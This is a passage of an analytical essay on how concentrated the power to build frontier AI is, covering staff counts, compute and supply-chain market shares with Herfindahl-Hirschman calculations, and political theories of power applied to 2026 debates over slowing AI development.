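Lists that include people's roles can also mislead. *K2-Horizon* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2026) credits 11 people with the data for pre-training, 17 with the data for an intermediate stage and 30 with the data for later training. Those 58 entries cover only 35 people, because many worked on more than one stage. Mikhail Yurochkin led the data work for both pre-training and the intermediate stage. A count of only those with a large say over the data would be much closer to one than to 35.

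### An estimate from staff numbers

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Dear Hueman's *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026). Its rivals' figures are hard to compare. Epoch AI points out that many OpenAI employees have support jobs whose counterparts at Google aren't counted as Google DeepMind staff. The estimate below therefore starts with OpenAI and makes the crude assumption that the other four developers with the most compute are about the same size.

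The estimate should exclude employees who don't do technical work. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs made up 28% of OpenAI's job postings and 31% of Anthropic's, up from 18% and 17% a year earlier. Postings show whom a company wants to hire, so the share among current staff is probably lower. After also accounting for lawyers, recruiters, accountants and other non-technical staff, it seems reasonable to assume that 50% to 70% of employees are technical. If each developer has 6,250 employees, the midpoint of OpenAI's two figures, and 60% of them are technical, each has 3,750 technical staff.

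Most of them build products, keep the service running or protect it from attack, rather than shape a frontier training run. No public source gives the share who do shape one, so any figure is a guess, but the contributor lists help set its limits. A 2% share would be 75 people at each developer, about as many as the core group for Gemma 4, and a 20% share would be 750, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek lists in research and engineering. The total across five developers would be 375 to 3,750 people.

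The table shows how much each assumption affects the total. Each row varies one assumption and holds the others at 6,250 employees, a technical share of 60% and a 5% share who shape a training run. With all three at these values, the total is about 940.

| Assumption varied | Range | Total at five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Employees at each developer | 4,500 to 8,000 | 675 to 1,200 |
| Share who are technical | 50% to 70% | 780 to 1,090 |
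| Share of technical staff who shape a training run | 2% to 20% | 375 to 3,750 |

The lowest values for every assumption give 225 people, and the highest give 5,600. Most of that spread comes from the last assumption, the share of staff who count as builders, which is partly a matter of definition. Rao's "under 1,000" fits a share of about 5%, and his "couple hundred" fits about 1%, or 40 people at each company. Better staff figures would therefore do little to settle the argument. That would require deciding whether builders include an engineer who fixes a fault that would have ruined a training run, or only the researcher who designed the run.

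Epoch's list of companies with models above 10^25 FLOP includes seven outside the top five. If each had a core group of 50, they would add 350 people, which would nearly double the low estimate but make little difference to the high one.

The estimate covers people who do this work now, but more people could learn it. In January 2025, the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* argued that the supply of AI workers is fixed only in the very short run, because students graduate, researchers immigrate and people switch from other fields. American universities awarded only 205 doctorates labelled "artificial intelligence" in 2022, but they awarded 1,484 in computer science, and many of those graduates could do AI work. The report also noted that OpenAI had hired researchers straight from high school.

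The Council found that postings for AI software jobs grew by about 32% a year from 2015 to 2022, while relevant doctorates grew by about 3%. But those postings cover much more than frontier training, and a doctorate doesn't give anyone experience of a training run on tens of thousands of chips. People mostly get that experience by working for a company that owns or rents the chips. Experienced people are therefore scarce partly because few organisations do this kind of training, so their small number is not separate evidence of concentration.

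### What experience is worth

Inexperience can make a model much more expensive to train. When Databricks released its open model DBRX in 2024, it said the training run had cost $10 million. In Newcomer's *Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi*, its chief executive later admitted that the company had spent about $20 million on the cluster, with only $4 million going on the run that produced the model and about $16 million on downtime and mistakes.

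Losses in that proportion on a $400 million run would come to $1.6 billion. A frontier developer with experienced staff would presumably waste much less, but it might still pay someone $10 million a year to avoid even a small part of such losses. DBRX was still released, which shows that a company with inexperienced staff can finish a model if it can afford the mistakes.

Pay has risen accordingly. The median package at OpenAI in 2024 was $925,000, including bonuses and equity, according to Sloan. A year later, top OpenAI researchers regularly received more than $10 million a year and Google DeepMind had offered some people $20 million, according to Reuters' sources in The Daily Herald's *OpenAI, Google, xAI in fierce battle for superstar AI talent*. Top engineers at large technology companies averaged about $542,000. Companies also tried to keep the people they had. Fortune (2025) reported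 that Google DeepMind was keeping some researchers on full pay for six to twelve months so that they could not join a rival. It also reported that OpenAI had offered bonuses of more than $2 million, plus at least $20 million in equity, to people who might leave for a start-up founded by its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

The largest figures are disputed. Wired reported that Meta had hired people for as much as $300 million over four years, but *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* noted that a Meta spokesperson called such statements false. Ghodsi told Business Insider that he didn't think anyone was getting offers of $100 million. He added that chief executives have a reason to claim that their staff refused such offers from rivals, because an employee who is then offered half as much will "feel really insulted". Ghodsi isn't neutral either, since he employs AI researchers and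 would like their pay to be lower.

High pay shows that companies compete hard for a person, but it doesn't show that they would fail without that person. Some companies have acted as if they could manage. Fortune (2025) reports that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both said they would not match rivals' offers. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Apple did not counter when Meta offered a package worth hundreds of millions of dollars to Ruoming Pang, who oversaw Apple's AI models.

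### Whether anyone is irreplaceable

OpenAI and Meta still build leading models after losing many important researchers, which suggests that those researchers could be replaced. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, left later that year. The Wall Street Journal's *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* reported that more than 20 OpenAI colleagues followed Murati to her start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, many of them from the team that had built ChatGPT. Alec Radford, who wrote the original GPT paper, also left. Yet in May 2026 an OpenAI model had the highest score on Epoch's capability index. Meta was close behind, although most of the researchers who wrote its first LLaMA paper had left.

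DeepSeek has been more stable. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper on further training of DeepSeek's models, reprints the DeepSeek-V3 author list in its bibliography, and about three quarters of the first hundred names appear again in the V4 report. Among the missing is Fuli Luo, now the corresponding author of Xiaomi's report on MiMo-V2-Flash, which she built with 56 other core contributors. DeepSeek finished V4 without her. Her move may well have helped Xiaomi, but we can't tell how much from the author lists.

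This evidence is limited because OpenAI and Meta could replace the people they lost partly by hiring from the same small pool, often at great expense. A company that can survive the loss of any one expert may still need experts. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that research programmes depend on trust and shared knowledge, and that frequent departures can interrupt projects. A whole team may therefore be much harder to replace than its most famous member.

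Famous researchers have also had mixed results when they started again elsewhere. Investors valued Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, at about $32 billion in 2025, but Mealha reported in May 2026 that it had yet to release a commercial product. Its chief executive has also left for Meta. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion, and four of its co-founders left within a year. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) gives the likely reason: such founders still need enormous amounts of compute, access to data and investors who will tolerate long losses, which favours Google, Microsoft and Meta. Former OpenAI employees did build a frontier developer in Anthropic, which they founded in 2021, but it has had to raise billions of dollars to spend on compute.

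Other teams have caught up without the people who made the original advance. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small group of academics nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, with little public information to work from. Several developers also followed OpenAI's o1 with their own reasoning models. Knowing that something can be done encourages others to put effort into it, and researchers who change jobs or gossip spread some of the details.

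Rao himself told The Verge that Meta had started years after OpenAI and Anthropic and "basically caught up", and that xAI had done so extremely fast. He thought they could do this because models had stopped improving. But the best scores on Epoch's index have kept rising, so newcomers have had to improve faster than the leaders to catch up. Both companies relied on experienced people. Elon Musk recruited engineers for xAI from Tesla, and later more than a dozen researchers and engineers from Meta.

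Pimentel's article in The Blaze argues for the importance of individual genius, saying that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, might not have appeared in 2017 without Vaswani and his collaborators. He may be right about the date, but they published the design, and companies that never employed any of them have built on it. One researcher can bring an idea forward by months or years and give an employer a lucrative temporary lead, but that is much less influence than deciding whether anyone builds the technology.

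### When models do the research

All these counts assume that people do the work. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic produced the figures itself, using its own models to make the ratings, so they are a rough indication at best.

If 26% of the work no longer took any human time, 74 people could do what had taken 100, or the same 100 could do about 35% more. The actual saving must be smaller, because people still have to supervise. If the share reached 90%, again ignoring supervision, ten people could do the work of 100. Even the high estimate of 3,750 would then fall to 375, provided that developers did not use the saving to do more research. So far they have kept hiring, and OpenAI planned to add about 3,500 people this year, though many of those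 jobs are in sales.

The number of people who could do the work might rise at the same time. An engineer with little experience of large training runs could use a model to find faults that only a veteran would once have recognised. This would help most at companies that already have the chips and the best models, because the engineer would still need computing power to run experiments.

Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that some researchers expect their expertise to command such high pay only briefly, and fear that they will lose bargaining power as AI systems take over more of the work. According to Newser's *Bidding Wars for AI's Top Talent Would Make an NBA Star Blush*, a Bloomberg columnist had also predicted that the hiring rush would be short, because more people would learn the skills and AI would eventually do the work itself. The rush had not ended by that summer. Noam Shazeer,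 whom Rao had named as someone almost impossible to replace, had just left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help to build their successors. If that work succeeds, developers will need fewer researchers, and those researchers will have less influence when they threaten to resign.

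## How concentrated each layer is, from chips to models

Five developers used about 38% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Some of their suppliers have much larger shares of their own markets. TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins silicon and memory into a finished AI chip, and ASML makes every machine that can print the most advanced circuits. Economists have standard measures for comparing such shares, but the results depend heavily on how one defines the market, and a high score doesn't always mean a company can dictate terms.

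### How to measure concentration

The simplest measure is the concentration ratio, the combined market share of the largest few companies. It doesn't show how that share is divided among them, so the four-firm ratio is 100% whether four companies hold 25% each or one holds 70% and the other three hold 10% each.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares, distinguishes these two markets. The four equal companies score 4 × 25² = 2,500, while the lopsided market scores 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny companies scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number, the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. It is 4 for the even market and 1.9 for the lopsided one.

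American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, equivalent to 5.6 companies of equal size. They lowered the threshold from 2,500 in 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a preprint that scores AI's whole supply chain on the index.

### The five developers with the most compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of how much compute each of the five largest users had in December 2025. OpenAI had 1.743 million H100-equivalents (28.4% of the five users' total), Google DeepMind 1.583 million (25.8%), Anthropic 1.190 million (19.4%), Meta Superintelligence Labs 0.996 million (16.3%) and SpaceXAI 0.615 million (10.0%). The squares of those shares add up to about 2,220, which gives an effective number of 4.5 equal-sized users.

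That is above the American threshold, but counting only five companies made a score below it very unlikely, because even five equal companies score 2,000. Adding ten Chinese developers with 100,000 H100-equivalents each would lower the score to about 1,660, below the threshold, even though the original five companies' compute would not change. Together, the ten would have about as much compute as Epoch thinks all Chinese companies own.

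The other option is to measure the five against all the AI compute in the world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Some of those chips were not yet installed in data centres. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

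| What counts as the market | Total (million H100-equivalents) | Share of the five | HHI points from the five | Range of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five developers only | 6.1 | 100% | 2,220 | 2,060 to 2,810 |
| Running chips, two-quarter delay | 12 | 51% | 580 | 275 to 1,210 |
| Running chips, one-quarter delay | 16 | 38% | 325 | 155 to 680 |
| All chips sold | 20 | 31% | 210 | 100 to 435 |

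Measured against 16 million, the five contribute only about 325 points. Other users add to the index, but if none of them has more compute than OpenAI, the total can't exceed about 970. By this measure, the use of AI compute isn't concentrated. The rest of the compute goes to smaller developers, to companies that run open-weight models, and to systems that recommend videos and advertisements or generate images. Many of these users have no interest in training a frontier model, so their compute does little to challenge the five. The narrow market is therefore more useful for judging competition at the frontier, and the wide one for judging the five developers' share of the AI industry.

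### How far the estimates could be wrong

Epoch AI is most confident in its chip estimate for SpaceXAI, whose data centres it can observe, and fairly confident in its estimate for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch converted that power into a number of chips. Epoch assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, then divided the power by what each type of chip draws. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending on cloud services came to 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power.

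The Anthropic estimate is less reliable. It starts from OpenAI's claim, in a memo to its investors, that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI has a reason to make its competitor look small. Epoch allowed for this with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million.

Epoch estimated that 69% of the 4.98 million H100-equivalents Google owned were running, and attributed 46% of those to Google DeepMind. The 46% figure involves a lot of guesswork. Google has said that about half its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, but it doesn't publish DeepMind's share of either half. Epoch's interval for DeepMind runs from 1.01 to 2.55 million H100-equivalents, so DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI. Meta's interval is nearly as wide, because Epoch had to guess how Meta divides its chips between its AI lab and the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

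The last column of the table shows the range of scores these intervals allow. For the five alone, the score is lowest when the estimates are as even as the intervals allow, and highest when DeepMind is far ahead of the others. The effective number therefore lies between 3.6 and 4.9, but both ends are unlikely because several estimates would have to be wrong in particular directions at once. In the other rows, the ends of the range come from setting all five estimates to the bottom or the top of their intervals.

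The uncertainty affects the five developers' share of world compute much more, which could be anywhere from 27% to 55% of the 16 million. Epoch thinks they probably had less than half. The 51% in the row for a two-quarter delay is somewhat too high, because a longer delay would also mean Google and Meta had fewer chips running.

OpenAI and Anthropic's share of world compute is probably rising. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's grew about threefold, and that Anthropic's is probably growing faster still. In Epoch's deliberately simple illustration, the two companies start with 20% of world compute between them and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, giving them about 80% within five years. If they split their share evenly, their contribution to the world index would rise from 200 points to 3,200, because quadrupling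 a share multiplies its points by sixteen. Epoch doesn't expect this to continue unchecked, because the two companies would run out of other people's compute to take over and could then grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

### Owning compute and renting it

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Most of those chips belong to the five American hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates that these five companies' share of world AI compute rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Its newsletter gave rounder figures, from about 60% to "about two-thirds", but the rise is modest in both cases.

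Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone owns about a quarter of the world total and that Meta owns 2.31 million H100-equivalents. An article on longform.social gives Epoch's figures for the others as just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, roughly 2.5 million for Amazon and just over 1 million for Oracle. The site is not authoritative, but its numbers and those for Google and Meta add up to Epoch's 71%. They imply that the five owners contribute about 1,240 points to the index, so the full index for ownership is below 1,400 if nobody else owns more than Oracle. Ownership is therefore more concentrated than use, though still under the American threshold.

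Renting makes developers dependent on companies that are often their competitors. Anthropic gets most of its compute from Amazon and from Google, whose Gemini models compete with Anthropic's. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A developer can reduce this dependence by signing with more suppliers. OpenAI now rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, so no single supplier could easily shut it down. But suppliers can raise prices when compute is scarce, and Epoch AI reports that hourly rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% by May 2026.

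A developer that rents chips on a long contract usually decides what to run on them. An exception is when a cloud company sells access to the developer's model. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on compute that Epoch AI thinks could equal a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI probably can't redirect those chips to research, so Epoch leaves them out of OpenAI's total. Epoch does count the chips that cloud companies use to serve Anthropic's models in the total for Anthropic, which pays for the compute and records the revenue.

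A separate index for each layer also doesn't show when one company operates in several. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, which make up about three quarters of the compute it owns. It also runs one of the three largest cloud businesses, trains a frontier model and puts that model into its search engine. If its cloud business lost a customer, its AI lab, DeepMind, could use the chips. Anthropic has no such second use for its compute and does not design its own chips.

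### Up the supply chain

Akimitsu argues that public debate about competition has focused on model developers, the least concentrated part of the industry. Akimitsu's concentration scores are low for developers and very high for suppliers several steps earlier in the chain. The table gives the main results. Akimitsu squares only the shares of firms that a source names, so each HHI is a minimum and each effective number is a maximum.

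| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of models on OpenRouter | 19% (one provider) | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three together) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (SK Hynix) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |
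| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

High-bandwidth memory is fast memory that chip makers stack beside the processor so that the processor doesn't wait for data. Advanced packaging connects the two. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography uses very short-wavelength light to print the smallest features on the silicon. Gallium is a metal that some chips require. The gallium figures are by country.

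The cloud score agrees with a second source. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google 29%, 20% and 13% of spending in the third quarter of 2025, and the squares of those shares sum to 1,410. The score has risen since then. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* reports a combined share of 67% for the three in the second quarter of 2026, which would contribute about 1,500 points even if split equally. These figures cover all cloud services, including ordinary storage and web hosting, so they are only a rough guide to AI.

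The memory score of 4,174 also matches market shares for the third quarter of 2025. *SK Hynix' Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM* (Lapedus) reports 57% for SK Hynix, 22% for Samsung and 21% for Micron, which give exactly that score. By the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% and Samsung 33%, according to SamMobile (2026). If Micron had the rest, the score had fallen to about 3,880. High-bandwidth memory is a type of DRAM, and DRAM as a whole is less concentrated, with a score of about 2,750 based on the shares in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. The exact matches show that Akimitsu's arithmetic is correct, but they don't independently confirm the shares, which Akimitsu took from the same research firms.

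The packaging score of 8,100 is the square of TSMC's 90% share, which is one market researcher's estimate. Even if the true share were 80%, the score would be between 6,400 and 6,800, and the layer would still be extremely concentrated. The lithography score requires no estimate because ASML has no competitor.

For AI chips, the preprint gives the leading firm's share as 86% but doesn't give an index. That share alone would contribute about 7,400 points. Nvidia's share is lower in Epoch AI's count, which includes the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or about 65% of the 20 million sold, which would contribute about 4,200 points. Google's TPUs would add roughly 350. The two sources cover different periods, but much of the gap probably comes from whether the market includes chips that companies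 make for their own data centres. For a start-up that wants to buy chips outright, the leading firm's share is closer to 86%, while one that can rent TPUs has more choice.

### Is the model layer really the least concentrated?

The low score for models is the weakest part of Akimitsu's argument. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Chinese developers accounted for about 66% of its activity in July 2026. Yet Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Evidently, OpenRouter's users either are not typical customers or use cheap models heavily and spend their money elsewhere. Akimitsu acknowledges that the figure is a snapshot of a single platform.

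A measure based on revenue would give a very different result. If OpenAI and Anthropic earn equal amounts, those eight companies alone form a market with a score above 4,100. Including Google, Meta and everyone else would lower the score, but probably not to 1,150.

Akimitsu also reports a score of about 490 based on how many frontier models each organisation released in 2025. That sample includes 164 models, a much looser definition of "frontier" than any cut-off used here so far. Epoch's list of 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP gives a score of about 1,370, with an effective number of 7.3. A count of models also ignores how good or widely used they are. A developer that releases five mediocre models counts five times as much as one that releases a single model used by hundreds of millions of people.

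The model layer's concentration score ranges from about 500 to over 4,000, depending on the measure. Packaging and lithography are more concentrated than the model layer on any of these measures, so Akimitsu is right about the top of the supply chain. But model development isn't necessarily the most competitive layer, because the compute of the five leading developers scores higher than the cloud market.

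### Counting countries instead of companies

The same data look much more concentrated by country than by developer. Of Epoch's 33 large models, American developers trained 26, Chinese developers four, French developers two and a Saudi developer one. The concentration score is about 6,400 for countries, against 1,370 for developers, and the effective number of countries is 1.6.

Akimitsu finds that the country score rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models released by July, so it could change a great deal. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American organisations 68, which gives a score of about 4,000. The increase from 2023 to 2025 is less than half the increase from 2023 to 2026.

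Even the leading country differs between these samples. China is slightly ahead in the broad sample but far behind among the largest training runs. Both results can be right, because Chinese developers release many models that took comparatively little compute to train.

Ownership of compute is more lopsided. The five American hyperscalers own 71%, so the United States contributes more than 5,000 points even without counting other American companies. Chinese companies own just over 5%, according to Epoch AI. That figure omits smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch thinks the smuggling could be significant but doubts that it involves the millions of chips needed to narrow the gap substantially.

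American companies run many of their data centres abroad. CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300 With AWS, Google, Microsoft Owning Over Half* reports that the United States has 55% of the capacity of the world's largest data centres, though this includes ordinary computing as well as AI, so it isn't directly comparable with the 71%. When a company's chips are abroad, both its home government and the government of the host country may have some authority over them.

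Further up the chain, the dominant country changes from step to step. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung had 83% of high-bandwidth memory in the second quarter of 2026, which gives a country score of about 7,200 if the American company Micron had the rest. Taiwan has 92% of the most advanced chip manufacturing, ASML is Dutch, and China produces nearly all the gallium. The United States has most of the compute and the largest models, but would struggle to build new AI chips without companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Those companies in turn rely on American customers for much of their AI revenue.

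### Concentration and market power

Many economists would object to inferring power directly from these scores. Akimitsu summarises two well-known versions of this objection from 2019. Carl Shapiro argued that a market can become concentrated because efficient companies win customers, and that a company with a large share may be unable to raise its price if rivals can enter easily or its customers have bargaining power. Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton warned against inferring how companies behave from how many there are, and called for detailed studies of individual industries.

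The memory market shows why they are cautious. High-bandwidth memory is a more concentrated market than ordinary DRAM. In the second quarter of 2026, its price was lower than a year earlier, while the price of ordinary DRAM was surging from one quarter to the next, according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) forecasts a sharp rise in the price of high-bandwidth memory in 2027, with the same three suppliers. The fall came partly from delays to a new generation of memory, so the number of suppliers explains little about the price in either year.

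In DRAM, scarcity may matter more than concentration, which seems to matter mainly when supply is short. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* forecasts that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron will make about $1.7 trillion in operating profit from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. It also forecasts that their free cash flow from DRAM in 2026 will be about 65% higher than their total for the previous decade. The same three companies dominated the market when profits were low. Demand has since risen, and they can keep most of the gain because few others can make DRAM.

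Nvidia's customers are also concentrated. Epoch AI notes that the five largest accounted for just over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. Google and Amazon also design chips that can replace some of Nvidia's. Nvidia can still charge high prices while demand exceeds supply, but losing several of its largest customers would sharply reduce its revenue.

Electricity can constrain everyone even though its supply is not concentrated. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, according to Akimitsu, and the wait can stop a data centre even where many companies compete to sell power.

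Akimitsu replies that the usual objection is weaker for a single production step with no substitute. Economists who argue about concentration often disagree about the boundary of the market, such as whether a shop competes with others in its town or across the country. The boundary is clear for a chip maker that needs an extreme-ultraviolet machine, because only ASML sells one. If ASML refuses to sell, the chip maker can't produce the most advanced chips, and everyone who needs those chips suffers too.

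This reply is persuasive for lithography and, for at least several years, for packaging. It is much less persuasive for high-bandwidth memory, even though that layer's concentration score is more than twice the American threshold. Samsung's share rose from 21% to 33% in one quarter of 2026, so buyers can switch suppliers fairly quickly, and none of the three suppliers could stop the industry alone. The reply also covers only the ability to withhold a product. ASML's monopoly gives it no influence over what developers train models to do, and if it refused to sell, it would lose the customers that pay for its research.

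Cheap inputs can be chokepoints too. If gallium accounts for 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price makes the chip only about 0.1% more expensive. But without gallium, the manufacturer can't make the chip at all. So a gallium supplier has little power to make AI more expensive but may have considerable power to interrupt it, as China's export restrictions since 2023 have shown.

Such chokepoints needn't be permanent. Akimitsu compares where minerals lie in the ground with where companies process them. For graphite, the country score is 1,833 for reserves, 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for processing, and other minerals follow the same pattern. China's position therefore rests mainly on plants that other countries could build. Gallium doesn't need its own mine, because it is a by-product of refining bauxite into alumina. Western companies refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover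 almost none of the gallium in it, and Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Since 2023, companies have announced projects to recover gallium in Australia, Canada, Greece and elsewhere. Until those plants are running, a manufacturer that loses its Chinese supply has few other places to buy gallium at any price.

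## What it means to have power over an outcome

A gallium supplier's ability to interrupt chip production is one kind of power. An actor may also win open disputes, keep awkward questions from coming up, change what other people want, or affect events in some other way. The companies that build frontier models have some of these powers and lack others. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some of their work, which is some evidence of how much a single developer can change.

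### Disputes, agendas and wants

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that the people at the top of America's largest corporations, armed forces and federal government made the country's most important decisions. He inferred this largely from the positions they held and the schools, clubs and careers they shared. Tristan Harris makes a similar inference, from who runs the companies to who decides, when he complains that six people decide for eight billion.

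The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958) that a high position gives someone only the potential for control. Anyone who claims that an elite rules, he wrote, should first say exactly who belongs to it. They should then take a fair sample of important decisions on which the elite and other groups wanted different things, and check whether the elite regularly got its way. Dahl also pointed out that a group needs unity as well as resources, so a united group can defeat a stronger but divided one.

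A dispute in September 2026 is one case for Dahl's sample. Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). *Who Can Say No?* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Eleven weeks later, Amodei was still asking Congress for a law.

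On Dahl's test, this counts against the idea that a few company heads rule. But it is only one decision, and it's unclear how much the heads wanted to win it. Each could have slowed his own company without anyone's permission, and Alberto notes that some readers took the essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing.

Dahl's test works badly for decisions that nobody gets to contest. Anthropic planned to start pre-training its next model in November 2026, then moved the start to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a sceptical software blog, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date. A researcher who studies only open disputes would miss both decisions, even though the timing of a frontier training run matters a great deal.

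Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticized Dahl in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), arguing that people also exercise power when they confine public debate to questions that don't threaten them. A possible example is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026), which calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and offers legislators five principles for continuing more carefully. If Congress considers only those principles, it will rule out a pause without voting on it.

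Critics have tried to widen the debate. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's first essay, arguing that the industry shouldn't police itself at all. Both could publish their objections freely, so Amodei's control over the agenda is limited.

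People may have reasons for not raising a question even when nobody has suppressed it. Amodei says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. If he is right, a lack of interest in slowing down before then is poor evidence that companies kept the subject off the agenda. Better evidence would show who wanted to raise it and what stopped them.

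Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that the most effective way to avoid conflict is to shape people's wants so that they never object, even to things that harm them. Amodei describes a milder version. He asks new recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. thezvi likes the idea but worries that applicants may mention a practice only to seem a good fit at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice helps recruitment. Whether or not the applicants are sincere, Anthropic changes what its rivals want without winning a dispute or keeping an issue off the agenda.

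Lukes's approach is hard to apply when people have ordinary reasons for what they want. About 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and a third of the country's wealth depends on the same shares, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A saver with a pension in those shares may want AI development to continue at full speed because they would lose money if the shares fell. One could also say the industry has manufactured that wish. Deciding between the two explanations requires a view of the saver's true interests, and people who disagree about the dangers of AI will also disagree about what those interests are.

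### Vetoes and making a difference

Someone has a veto if they can stop an outcome on their own. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where a controller asks every station and a single "no-go" holds the rocket on the ground. Lawfare reports that in June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept" because any one of those developers can veto the slowdown by refusing to join.

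A developer can veto a slowdown, since its refusal to join can keep the race going, but it can't veto AI, since the race continues if it stops work. The idea of a veto is also a poor way to describe delay. Anthropic's postponement of its next training run isn't a veto, because the model can still be built later, but the extra weeks could matter if the company uses them well.

Counterfactual influence covers such cases because it is the difference between what happens given an actor's choice and what would have happened otherwise. Amodei claims this kind of influence for Anthropic, whose founders believed it could reduce the overall risk from AI, compared with a world without it, because other developers would adopt its safety methods. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi gives that effect more weight and thinks even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate.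 Neither can observe the world without Anthropic, so it's hard to say whether it has reduced the risk or increased it.

Counterfactual influence can also give strange results. Suppose two developers are about to release equally capable models on the same day. If either one held back, the public would still get that capability on time, so neither makes a difference alone, although together they determine whether the public gets it that day. An engineer whose typing error ruins a training run makes a large difference by accident, but few people would call that power.

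### Voting on a slowdown

The Banzhaf index measures power in votes where members have unequal weights. The lawyer John Banzhaf used it in 1965 to show that some members of a county board in New York had votes but could never change a result. To calculate it, one lists all possible coalitions and finds those with enough weight to win. A member has a swing in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that member. The member's index is its number of swings divided by the total number of swings for all members.

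Suppose the five developers with the most compute agree to vote on slowing down, and the slowdown takes effect if members with at least 60% of their combined compute join. The table uses their shares at the end of 2025, calculated from Epoch AI's median estimates.

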